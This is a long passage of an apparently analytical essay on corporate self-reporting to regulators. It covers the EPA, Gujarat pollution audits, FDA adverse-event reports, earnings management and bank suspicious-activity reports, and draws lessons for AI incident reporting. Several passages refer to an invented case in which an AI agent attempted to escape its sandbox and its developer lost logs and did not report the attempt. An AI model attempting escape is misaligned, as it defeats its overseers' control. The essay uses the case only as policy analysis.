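The Audit Policy remains in force, but the EPA changed its approach to enforcement in December 2025. Craig Pritzlaff, then acting head of the agency's enforcement office, told staff in a memo to put "compliance first". E&E News' *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?* reports that the memo favors getting violators to comply quickly before trying tougher enforcement and tells employees to seek approval from senior leaders. The memo also bars settlements in which a polluter funds environmental projects, like the ones DuPont agreed to. In Bloomberg's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus*, lawyer J. Michael Showalter saw less of a break with the past, saying the office had always emphasized compliance and tried to work with companies.

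The memo is meant to promote voluntary compliance through self-reporting and audits, according to Mondaq's *Compliance First*. Toffel and Short's findings suggest that it could do the opposite. If companies report violations because they expect inspectors to catch them, a company that expects only a request to fix the problem gains little by reporting early. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) adds that, without an audit privilege or lower penalties for companies that audit, the memo gives them little new reason to do so.

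By contrast, *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, by another law firm, Butler Snow, advises companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while the agency "remains in this" orientation. Companies that take this advice would disclose more now because they doubt the leniency will last, much as the chemical companies did in 1991. A temporary promise may therefore produce a burst of disclosures about old violations without making companies more candid in the long run.

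### Are the reports true?

A company can file its reports on time and still send false figures. Since the late 1980s, large American industrial plants have had to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants often estimate these amounts instead of measuring them, and the EPA has limited means of checking them.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compares plants' reports of their chemical emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions of some chemicals, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in the surrounding air.

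They also examined the first digits of the reported amounts. In many collections of real measurements, about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Made-up numbers rarely follow it. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings fit the pattern but the plants' reports did not.

Neither test can show that a particular plant lied. Wind, traffic and plants too small to report all affect air monitor readings, and honest rounding or crude estimates can distort first digits. Because lead was heavily regulated, plants may have had more to fear from reporting a high number, but they may equally have wanted to look good to neighbors and investors. The study gives good reason to distrust an improvement that appears only in companies' own figures, but it is much weaker evidence that fear of the government leads companies to misreport.

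### Who pays the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the incentives of the people who wrote pollution reports, then measured the pollution. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly audits by outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe how they worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. At the plants they selected:

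- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, so plants no longer controlled the money.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (smoke and dust), but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low that they looked implausible.

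Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Hiring more honest people cannot fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and those that had polluted most cut it most. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

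Reports thus became more truthful once the plants lost their power over the auditors, even though the regulator promised no leniency and kept all its powers. This works for facts that an outsider can measure again, such as the dust in a chimney. An AI developer's logs and test results could also be checked this way if an independent team had access to them. But no auditor could have checked the six hours of lost logs in the invented case, or known about January's failed escape attempt unless someone inside the company had recorded it.

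The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Randomly assigned auditors might still misreport if they knew that nobody would repeat their measurements, and repeat measurements might achieve little if plants could still dismiss an auditor for honesty. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

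## What does drug and medical device reporting show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on manufacturers, doctors and patients to report harm from drugs and medical devices, because nobody can repeat a patient's heart attack to check a report. In Gujarat, by contrast, independent engineers could measure a factory's smoke a second time. Companies have reason to fear these reports because the FDA can restrict or ban a product, patients can sue, and doctors can switch to a rival's product. In a few cases it is possible to tell which of these consequences a company was worried about.

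### How reports reach the agency

A drug company must report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning about it, according to eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. Serious reactions include deaths, hospital stays and birth defects, and a reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. In most cases, the company must report the reaction even if it doubts that the drug caused it. It reports other reactions every three months for the first three years after approval, then once a year.

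The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires device makers to report within 30 days any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The duty to report malfunctions covers some near misses, which the California and New York AI laws leave out. A similar rule for AI agents could have required the developer in the invented case to report the failed escape attempt in January.

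The device statute on govinfo requires hospitals to report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors may report voluntarily. About 85% of reports of drug reactions go to the manufacturer, which must forward the serious and unexpected ones to the FDA, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015). The FDA therefore learns of many dangerous reactions from the company with the most to lose. This weakness is relevant to AI because Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, among others, propose a similar system for it in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

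### A report is not an admission, but a jury may see it

Under the drug rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that the report is an admission. FindLaw's *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute* gives nearly the same wording for devices, and Congress put a general version into the statute (govinfo's *Safety report disclaimers*). Alan Minsk, a lawyer who advises drug companies, writes in *Adverse Event Reporting for Pharmaceutical Products* (2013) that the drug clause exists because the FDA recognized that companies would be reluctant to report if they feared prosecution or lawsuits.

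In a 2004 case about the diet drug Meridia, a federal judge in Ohio held that the clause leaves courts to decide whether a particular statement is an admission. The judge reasoned that it would hardly make sense for a company to tell the FDA that its drug had caused a patient's death and then escape liability by denying that this was an admission. The FDA itself had warned that a court's decision might depend on the report's contents. The clause therefore protects a company less if it states the cause plainly than if it leaves the cause open.

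Plaintiffs can also use reports without treating them as admissions. *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* (Brazil, Marshall and Abracen, 2001) describes courts that let juries see reports as evidence that a company knew about a risk and failed to warn people. In *Palmer v. A.H. Robins* (1984), a woman sued the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The court admitted reports of injuries different from hers because they were relevant to whether the company knew the device might be dangerous. The jury awarded her $600,000 in compensation and $6.2 million in punitive damages.

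Hospitals and doctors have much stronger protection. The device statute bars plaintiffs from using a hospital's or doctor's report in a private lawsuit unless the reporter knew that the information was false. In two 1999 cases about Medtronic pacemakers, courts relied on this bar in refusing to let plaintiffs seek information from such reports. But the bar does not mention manufacturers' reports.

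Lawyers advise manufacturers to write these reports with liability in mind. Minsk tells companies to give the FDA what the rules require and warns that anything more can increase their liability. Brazil and colleagues advise companies to avoid negative words about the product and to include any information that points to another cause of the problem.

However, Brazil and colleagues warn companies not to file fewer reports. One of a manufacturer's best defenses is that it did not know about a risk, and it loses that defense if a plaintiff shows that it heard about injuries and did not report them. Lawsuits therefore give companies a reason to file reports but also a reason to say little in them. The two articles show what lawyers recommended, but not how many companies followed the advice. Both focus mostly on the risk from plaintiffs, although Minsk adds that rivals and other government agencies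 can obtain reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

### How late are the reports?

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined more than 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected drug reactions that manufacturers sent the FDA. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) states that 160,383 of them, or 9.94%, missed the 15-day deadline. Reports of deaths were late more often than other reports. According to Andrews, companies took more than three months to forward almost 6% of the reports involving a death, compared with 4% of the rest.

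Everhart and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of 4.4 million device reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but this figure includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates. Only about 600,000 were demonstrably late, which is 13.5% of all the reports, or 16% of those with usable dates.

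| | Drug makers | Device makers |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2004 to June 2014 | September 2019 to December 2022 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 30 days |
| Reports examined | More than 1.6 million | 4,432,548 |
| Shown to be late | 9.94% | 13.5% |
| Late, among reports of deaths | About 12% | 7.4% |
| Late, among other reports | About 9% | 13.6% |

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies may need longer to verify a death. But the FDA does not ask companies to verify reports or decide what caused the reaction before forwarding them, and the researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. They also suspect that their figures are too low. In warning letters, the FDA has accused companies of misstating when they received a report and of classifying serious reactions as not serious, which avoids the 15-day deadline.

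If companies delay the reports they find most threatening, reports of deaths should be late most often. That is true of drugs but not of devices, where companies were late with 14% of malfunction reports and 7.4% of death reports. The share for deaths could be higher if many death reports had unusable dates. On the other hand, among device reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk ones. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that much of the problem lay in how particular companies handled reports, not in a fear shared across the industry. The study could not establish motives.

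Weak enforcement may explain more of the late reporting than fear does. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to report, but after the 2015 study the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills was still urging it to start using that power. Marinovic told Andrews that companies were systematically violating the rules, either because the rules were unreasonable or because enforcement was weak. Everhart and colleagues suggested that more active enforcement could deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive. Under the reporting inequality, even a small reason to delay is enough when a company expects almost no penalty.

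### Why doctors don't report

Doctors are a useful comparison because they usually lose no income when the FDA restricts a drug. Even so, they report few adverse reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions patients had with those that reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions.

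*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed research on the causes of under-reporting. In 95% of the studies, under-reporting was associated with ignorance, usually the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. It was associated with lack of time or interest in 77%, and with doubt about whether the drug was responsible in 67%. In 72%, doctors feared looking ridiculous if they reported a mere suspicion. This fear is closer to conformity as Penney describes it than to fear of punishment, and a promise of immunity would not reduce it.

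Surveys about devices have found similar results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled answers from about 5,000 healthcare professionals. Around 45% had encountered harm or another adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that more than 66% of intensive-care nurses at a Saudi hospital had experienced errors with devices, but only 2% could correctly identify the national reporting system.

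Some evidence also suggests that doubt about the cause delays reports. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time between a patient's reaction and the report to the FDA, before and after the agency issued a warning about that kind of reaction. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median fell from 328 days to 16. For varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, it fell from 173 days to 57. An FDA warning does not make lawsuits less likely and may well encourage them, so reduced fear is an unlikely explanation. A doctor who has read the warning is quicker to suspect the drug. The fall may look larger than it was, though, because reactions that happened late in the study could be counted only if they were reported quickly.

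An AI company's engineers could fail to report for the same reasons. The engineers in the invented case may have feared the consequences of reporting January's escape attempt, but they might equally have thought that a failed attempt didn't count as a reportable incident.

### Guidant's defibrillators and GlaxoSmithKline's Avandia

The device maker Guidant knew about a defect in its implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, but did not warn doctors. It learned in 2002 that one model could short-circuit just when it needed to deliver a shock. It corrected the design but kept selling units it had already made. In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died when his defibrillator failed. His doctors discovered that Guidant knew of 25 other failures and did not intend to tell anyone else, so they went to *The New York Times*. The paper published the story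 that May, and Guidant recalled the device in June.

Guidant argued that the failures were rare and that surgery to replace the devices might do patients more harm. That may have been a reasonable medical judgment, but patients and their doctors did not get to make it. Prosecutors said Guidant also misled the FDA in 2003 by telling it that changes to the defibrillator did not affect safety or effectiveness, and later failed to promptly report a correction to another model. The company pleaded guilty, and in 2011 a court ordered it to pay more than $296 million. Boston Scientific, which had bought Guidant, also agreed to pay patients up to $240 million.

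When Oukrop died, Johnson & Johnson had agreed to buy Guidant for $25.4 billion. After the recalls, it cut its offer to $21.5 billion, a difference many times larger than the eventual criminal penalty. Boston Scientific then outbid Johnson & Johnson. Guidant had begun concealing the flaw long before the deal, so the sale cannot have been its original motive, but the lower offer shows how much a company can lose from bad safety news before any court rules.

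GlaxoSmithKline sold Avandia, a diabetes drug that brought in about $3 billion in 2006. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that patients on Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. Many of the results came from a website where GlaxoSmithKline published its trials. The company had agreed to publish them in 2004 to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general over a different drug, so the state's legal action gave outsiders the evidence to question Avandia as well.

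In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to leaving certain Avandia safety data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. It settled with the government for $3 billion over several drugs. Roughly $900 million of that concerned Avandia, less than a third of the drug's sales in a single good year. Andrews adds that the FDA restricted the drug heavily in 2010 but lifted the special restrictions in 2013, after concluding that Avandia did not raise the risk to the heart. A company that believes its drug is safe may think that reporting incomplete data will cause unjustified panic. The reporting duty exists partly so that the company does not decide alone whether to withhold the data.

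*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four other drugs, in part because they had failed to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. It also describes gadodiamide, a dye for medical scans. In 2010 lawyers found a 1993 report by the manufacturer about mice that developed fibrosis, a harmful scarring of tissue, after receiving the dye. Private litigation uncovered this internal report years after it was written, as it did with DuPont's PFOA results.

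### What companies told investors about rejected drugs

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the reasons. Until 2025, the FDA usually kept these letters confidential if the drug remained unapproved, so investors depended on the company's account.

FDA researchers could read both the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs and the companies' press releases about them. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the press releases. They divided the letters into 687 statements and found only 93 of them (14%) in the press releases. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release, and 13 of the press releases that were issued did not match any statement in the letter. In seven letters,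 the FDA said that more patients had died among those who received the treatment, and only one company mentioned this.

A short press release could convey the main point of a letter without matching most of its statements, so the 14% figure may somewhat overstate how evasive companies were. But in 32 letters the regulator called for a new clinical trial of safety or efficacy, which can take years and cost a great deal. Brevity does not easily explain why companies did not disclose this in 13 of those cases.

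The study separates candor toward a regulator from candor toward the public, which most evidence mixes together. The FDA had written the letters, so the companies could not have been hiding these facts from the FDA. They were presumably worried about investors, customers and rivals. They left the facts out despite the risk of a lawsuit or an SEC investigation, perhaps because nobody outside could compare the two documents.

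The FDA changed that in July 2025, when it published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. It said that companies often misrepresented its reasons for rejecting a drug. In September it released 89 more letters, about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new ones promptly. The law firm Debevoise told companies to assume that every letter would become public and to avoid vague or promotional wording, because plaintiffs, the SEC and the Justice Department could now compare a company's account with the FDA's (Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026)). In this case, the fear of lawsuits pushes companies to say more. Minsk and Brazil and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice about reports that companies write themselves, which no official version can contradict.

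Publication may have drawbacks. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company asked the FDA for advance notice of each release and a chance to propose redactions, arguing that the agency might expose commercial secrets. In a news item from an industry conference, published in RAPS's *Expert*, the lawyer Eva Temkin asserts that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations. According to the headline, it may also hinder discussion between companies and the agency. That would be a chilling effect, but so far it is a prediction by a lawyer whose firm represents industry.

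The policy may not last. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appeared to have paused the releases in November 2026. Some letters have still reached the public. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, draws lessons from letters that two companies received later that month, though the FDA may not have released them. If publication stops, companies will again be largely free to describe a rejection as they like.

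### Fear of the regulator, or of everyone else?

Like the companies in the rejection-letter study, the drug maker Questcor was more open with the FDA, which could ban its drug, than with its shareholders. Andrews writes that it forwarded reports to the FDA about children who took its drug Acthar in 2013, including 20 who had died. Yet it did not mention these results as a risk in its financial reports. One reason may be that the FDA's rules specify exactly what a company must send and when, while the company has more discretion over what to tell investors.

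Guidant and GlaxoSmithKline did keep information from the FDA, but their cases are harder to interpret. The FDA could restrict their products, so fear of the agency was largely fear of lost sales. A promise not to fine either company for a frank report would not have removed that fear. When the FDA restricts a drug because of a danger that the manufacturer reported, it is also doing what Congress created it to do. AI developers worry about a different kind of state power, in which officials use a safety report to extract an unrelated concession, and none of these cases involved that.

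Fear of product lawsuits has the clearest effect on how companies are advised to write, and no-admission clauses have not removed that fear because judges can still let juries see the reports. Fear of lost sales and falling share prices better explains what companies withheld from the public. The evidence for fear of the regulator's penalties is weak. Companies sent the FDA more than 160,000 late drug reports while it had the power to withdraw approval and critics were still asking it to use that power. The companies seem to have been more indifferent to the agency than afraid of it.

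## Do companies slant reports when officials can reward or punish them?

Earning a large profit is legal, but it may prompt politicians to tax a company, investigate its prices or refuse it help. A company that makes its profit look smaller to avoid this is responding to what officials might choose to do, not to the threat of a fine for breaking the law. Accounting research therefore separates the effects of officials' discretion from those of ordinary penalties better than research on drug reporting does, because fear of the FDA was largely fear of losing sales.

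### Looking poorer to officials

Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, helped establish the political cost hypothesis. It predicts that companies exposed to politics, usually large ones, will prefer accounting methods that lower their reported profits. They tested it on companies' letters to the body that writes American accounting standards, about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. The letters fit the theory's prediction that large companies would support a change that reduced their reported earnings, while other companies would oppose it if the bookkeeping cost them enough.

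*Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) looked for slanted reporting in companies' accounts, rather than studying their lobbying over rules. American companies hurt by foreign competition could ask the government for tariffs or quotas, and the International Trade Commission considered their profits when deciding whether imports had injured them. A company that wanted help therefore had a reason to look unprofitable.

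Jones looked for slanting in accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid during the year. For example, a sale on credit adds to profit before the customer pays, and an allowance for customers who may never pay reduces profit. Managers estimate many of these amounts, so they can make a year look worse without misstating any cash. Jones used each company's earlier years to estimate its normal accruals, given the change in its sales and the value of its plant and equipment. Jones then treated the difference between the actual and estimated accruals as abnormal. If a company with $1 billion in assets would normally have accruals of minus $40 million but reported minus $60 million, the abnormal part is minus $20 million, or minus 2% of its assets.

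The study covered 23 companies in five industries, including cars, steel and footwear. Abnormal accruals lowered their profits in the year the commission completed its investigation. But the sample was small, and a company really hurt by imports may have to write off unsold stock, which also lowers accruals.

*Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) deals with part of that objection. It examined companies that accused foreign rivals of selling too cheaply. According to preliminary results that Welker described in QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, unexplained accruals raised profits by about 1% of assets in the years officials used as a baseline and lowered them by about 1% in the years of alleged injury. A company with €500 million in assets and a steady profit of €40 million would report €45 million and then €35 million,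 an apparent fall of 22%.

Companies lowered their reported profits more when the accounts would determine the size of the tariff. When officials reviewed existing tariffs after five years, companies had to show that the tariffs were helping, and they adjusted their reported profits upward instead. Real injury from imports would not easily explain either pattern. Welker added that in American data, companies that lowered their reported profits were more likely to win their cases, so the officials apparently did not detect the adjustments.

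Oil companies had a different reason to look poorer in 1990, when Iraq's invasion of Kuwait raised gasoline prices and politicians could accuse them of profiteering. *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies* finds that those expecting to profit from the crisis used accruals to reduce their reported quarterly earnings. Companies usually release good news early, but oil companies stopped doing so during the crisis. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* similarly finds that abnormal accruals fell at companies while the government investigated them for abusing their market power, but did not change at comparable companies.

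There is some evidence against the political explanation. When oil prices jumped again during the Arab Spring, the companies that lowered their reported earnings were mainly smaller producers, which politicians had less reason to single out. They may have been saving some profit for a leaner year. Still, the tariff studies are hard to explain without officials' discretion, because companies slanted their reports according to what officials were about to decide.

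These companies mostly stayed within the accounting rules, slanting estimates that only they were well placed to make. The equivalent in an AI incident report would be a judgment about how severe the incident was or how likely it is to happen again. Crawford and Sobel's theory of unverifiable messages predicts that companies would slant those judgments too. But it also assumes that officials learn to correct for the slant, which the trade officials seem not to have done.

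### Bad news that waits for the party congress

Companies can also slant a report by delaying it. *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) studied Chinese listed companies from 1993 to 2011, around meetings of the Communist Party's National Congress and promotions of senior provincial politicians. Bad news from local companies can damage a politician's career at these times, and the politician can influence those companies through state ownership, licenses and personal connections.

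The researchers could not observe withheld news directly, so they looked for its effect on share prices. When a company releases bad news as it arises, its share price tends to fall in small steps, but saving the news up leads to a sharp fall when it all comes out. The researchers measured how far each company's share returns were skewed toward sharp falls. Companies in the affected provinces had fewer sharp falls than usual before the political events and more afterwards. The effect was strongest in the three months before an event, among companies with closer political connections, and in provinces where factions and cronyism dominated politics.

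Newspapers also published fewer articles about these companies before the events. This suggests that someone was withholding information, but it may have been editors or officials rather than managers. The theory of unravelling predicts that investors will treat such silence as a bad sign, but the later crashes suggest that they did not fully do so.

In the tariff studies, trade officials were trying to find out how profitable a company was, while the provincial politicians in the Chinese study preferred that nobody find out, at least for a few months. A government that has bought an AI model, or publicly praised its developer, could also want a period without bad news. A promise not to punish the developer for reporting would then do little good, because the pressure would come from officials who did not want the report.

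### What banks tell examiners in private

Tariff cases and party congresses happen occasionally, but a bank deals with its regulators all the time. Regulators permanently assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks. The examiners can demand almost any record, and they discuss problems with managers long before anyone considers a formal penalty. They also have considerable discretion. A poor rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and make it harder to get approval for a merger.

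American law keeps most of the exchange between banks and their regulators secret. Examination reports and ratings belong to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy, and the bank generally may not publish them without permission. In a lawsuit, regulators can resist handing over their opinions and recommendations, but not plain facts, and a judge can override this protection for good cause. Under a 2006 law, a bank can give its regulator a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

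In 1992, a federal appeals court set out the main argument for keeping bank supervision secret. Supervision depends on informal and nearly continuous conversation, and banks and their supervisors would speak less frankly if they expected litigants to read what they said. Publishing a poor rating could also cause a run before the bank could fix the problem.

Critics reply that secrecy hides the regulators' failures as well as the banks'. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this from a Federal Reserve review published the following month. Earlier disclosure might have led depositors to leave sooner, but it would also have put more pressure on the bank and its examiners to act.

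Outside researchers cannot easily test whether secrecy makes banks more candid, because they cannot read what banks tell examiners. Some indirect evidence comes from a 1989 change, when Congress required regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that regulators then issued more orders, acted sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals. This suggests that secrecy had made regulators slower to act, which supports the critics. But the study did not measure banks' candor, and informal findings stayed secret throughout.

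Wells Fargo was not candid with its regulator, even in a confidential report. Its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was examining its sales practices. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, helped prepare a memo for the regulator. The memo left out how many employees had been fired or had resigned over sales misconduct, and it did not mention that the bank had proactively investigated only a very small share of the employees whose activity looked suspicious. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

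The second omission resembles leaving a muted alert out of an AI incident report, since both hide how little the company checked for problems. The executive's crime shows that keeping a report confidential does little to make it candid when the company fears the regulator who reads it, although one case does not show how banks usually behave. In the ratchet model, a bank also has a reason to hide things because it knows it will face the same agency next year.

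### How heavier fines can bury the useful reports

Banks also have to report customers whose transactions look like money laundering. In the United States, these suspicious activity reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report a criminal, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Banks once reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, by mistake.

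*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006; final version published 2011) models the effects of this imbalance. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is criminal. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. Investigators see whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. They fine the bank if they later prove that a transfer it did not report was money laundering.

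Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are criminal, and that monitoring flags 9 of them along with 99 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, investigators receive 108 reports, and one in 12 leads to a criminal. Only one of the other 892 transfers is criminal.

Suppose also that each report costs the bank $50 to file, and that investigators catch one in ten of the criminal transfers that banks fail to report. An unflagged transfer then has about a 1 in 8,900 chance of bringing a fine. If the fine is $100,000, the bank expects to lose about $11 by not reporting the transfer, so it does not file. If the fine is $1 million, it expects to lose $112, so it reports every transfer. Investigators then have 1,000 reports, of which one in 100 leads to a criminal, the same rate they would get by choosing transfers at random.

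Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $5 per transfer, the bank in this example will not monitor unless the fine is at least about $11,600. It starts reporting everything once the fine passes roughly $446,000. Between those amounts, it monitors transfers and reports only those it finds suspicious.

In Takáts's model, fines for missed reports should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate serious crimes harder anyway, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught. Raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts therefore thought the higher fines that followed the September 11 attacks were an understandable mistake. He suggested lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for every report, so that banks would pay for some of the investigators' time they waste.

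The American figures he collected fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed many more reports. But money laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports regardless of how suspicious the activity was, to avoid trouble with regulators. The decline in prosecutions is weaker evidence, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and reports can also help solve crimes charged under other laws.

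Studies of Italy disagree about whether pressure makes reports worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, including 325 that regulators inspected. After allowing for other differences, inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. The increase came mainly from banks that faced formal action after the inspection, even if it was only a letter of reprimand. Reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit considered high-risk also increased, so the additional reports were not all low-quality.

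The raw averages are less reassuring. Among inspected banks, high-risk reports rose from 12 to 19 per quarter, while low-risk ones rose from about 10 to 21. Investigators thus got a larger number of useful reports but had to find them among many more low-risk ones. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) used data from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that banks probably reported more innocent transactions but missed fewer criminal ones. They inferred these errors partly from a theoretical model, whereas Gara and colleagues had the intelligence unit's own rating of each report. Gara and colleagues therefore had more direct evidence, although they worked for the Bank of Italy, one of the two inspecting authorities.

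Italian banks also have to rate the risk of each report, which should help with the problem Takáts described. But they rated about 13 reports per quarter as high-risk, while the intelligence unit rated 10 that way. A bank that worries about seeming careless has a reason to exaggerate the risk, which makes its ratings less useful.

Regulators may be able to avoid a flood of poor reports by changing how they treat banks. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that after the United States and Europe began asking banks to use more of their own judgment, reports increased and got worse in most countries but became fewer and better in the Netherlands. They attributed the difference to legal institutions and culture, including a Dutch preference for educating banks over punishing them. However, a comparison of countries cannot rule out other causes.

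The number of reports filed in the United States is still growing. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* puts the fiscal 2025 total at 4.8 million. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which uses a separate count by calendar year, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for 2025 but also shows an 8% increase.

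*FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports that FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce unnecessary suspicious activity reports in October 2025, partly by telling banks that they did not have to document every decision not to file. This makes not filing slightly easier, but Takáts's model suggests that the penalty for a missed report matters more. According to OlarteMoure, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. Compliance officers who remember those fines may keep filing unnecessary reports despite the guidance.

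AI developers might not respond as banks do, because an incident report exposes the developer's own failures rather than a customer's suspicious activity. American law also protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. A developer facing heavy fines for missed reports would have little reason to send an agency every embarrassing failure. It might instead report thousands of harmless incidents, such as escape attempts that its sandbox had blocked, and describe the serious ones as briefly as the law allows.

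### A regulator that is also a customer and a critic

None of these companies dealt with a government quite like the one facing American AI developers, which can regulate them, buy from them and attack them in public. The tariff cases come closest to showing that officials' discretion alone can distort a report. But those companies wanted one favor and knew which number would decide it. An AI developer often cannot tell which way to slant its report. A procurement official may want evidence that a model is highly capable, while an official who controls exports may restrict the model because of that same evidence.

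Companies might slant their reports less when several audiences read them. Godsell and colleagues found that companies raising money from investors lowered their reported profits less, since looking injured would have hurt them with those investors. But an AI developer facing conflicting demands may find it safest to be vague, which a study of accounting figures would not detect.

The Chinese companies depended on the state in more ways, as AI developers may. American developers may find it harder to hold back bad news, because they have more to fear from independent journalists and courts than the Chinese companies did. Banks are used to officials with wide discretion, but bank examiners already have access to the banks' files. An AI agency that relies on developers' reports is much less likely to notice what those reports leave out.

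The Chinese study suggests a way to look for the effect in AI reports. If developers fear upsetting officials, the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it should lengthen before a large contract award or export decision and shorten afterwards. Researchers would need the date of discovery to check this. California's list of required contents for an incident report includes the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it.

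## Does protection from punishment bring fuller reports?

If fear of officials makes people guarded, they should report more openly once officials promise not to punish them. Aviation has tested this for 50 years, mostly with pilots and air traffic controllers who report their own mistakes. American hospitals and cybersecurity officials later adopted parts of the approach, with less success.

### Why pilots would write to NASA

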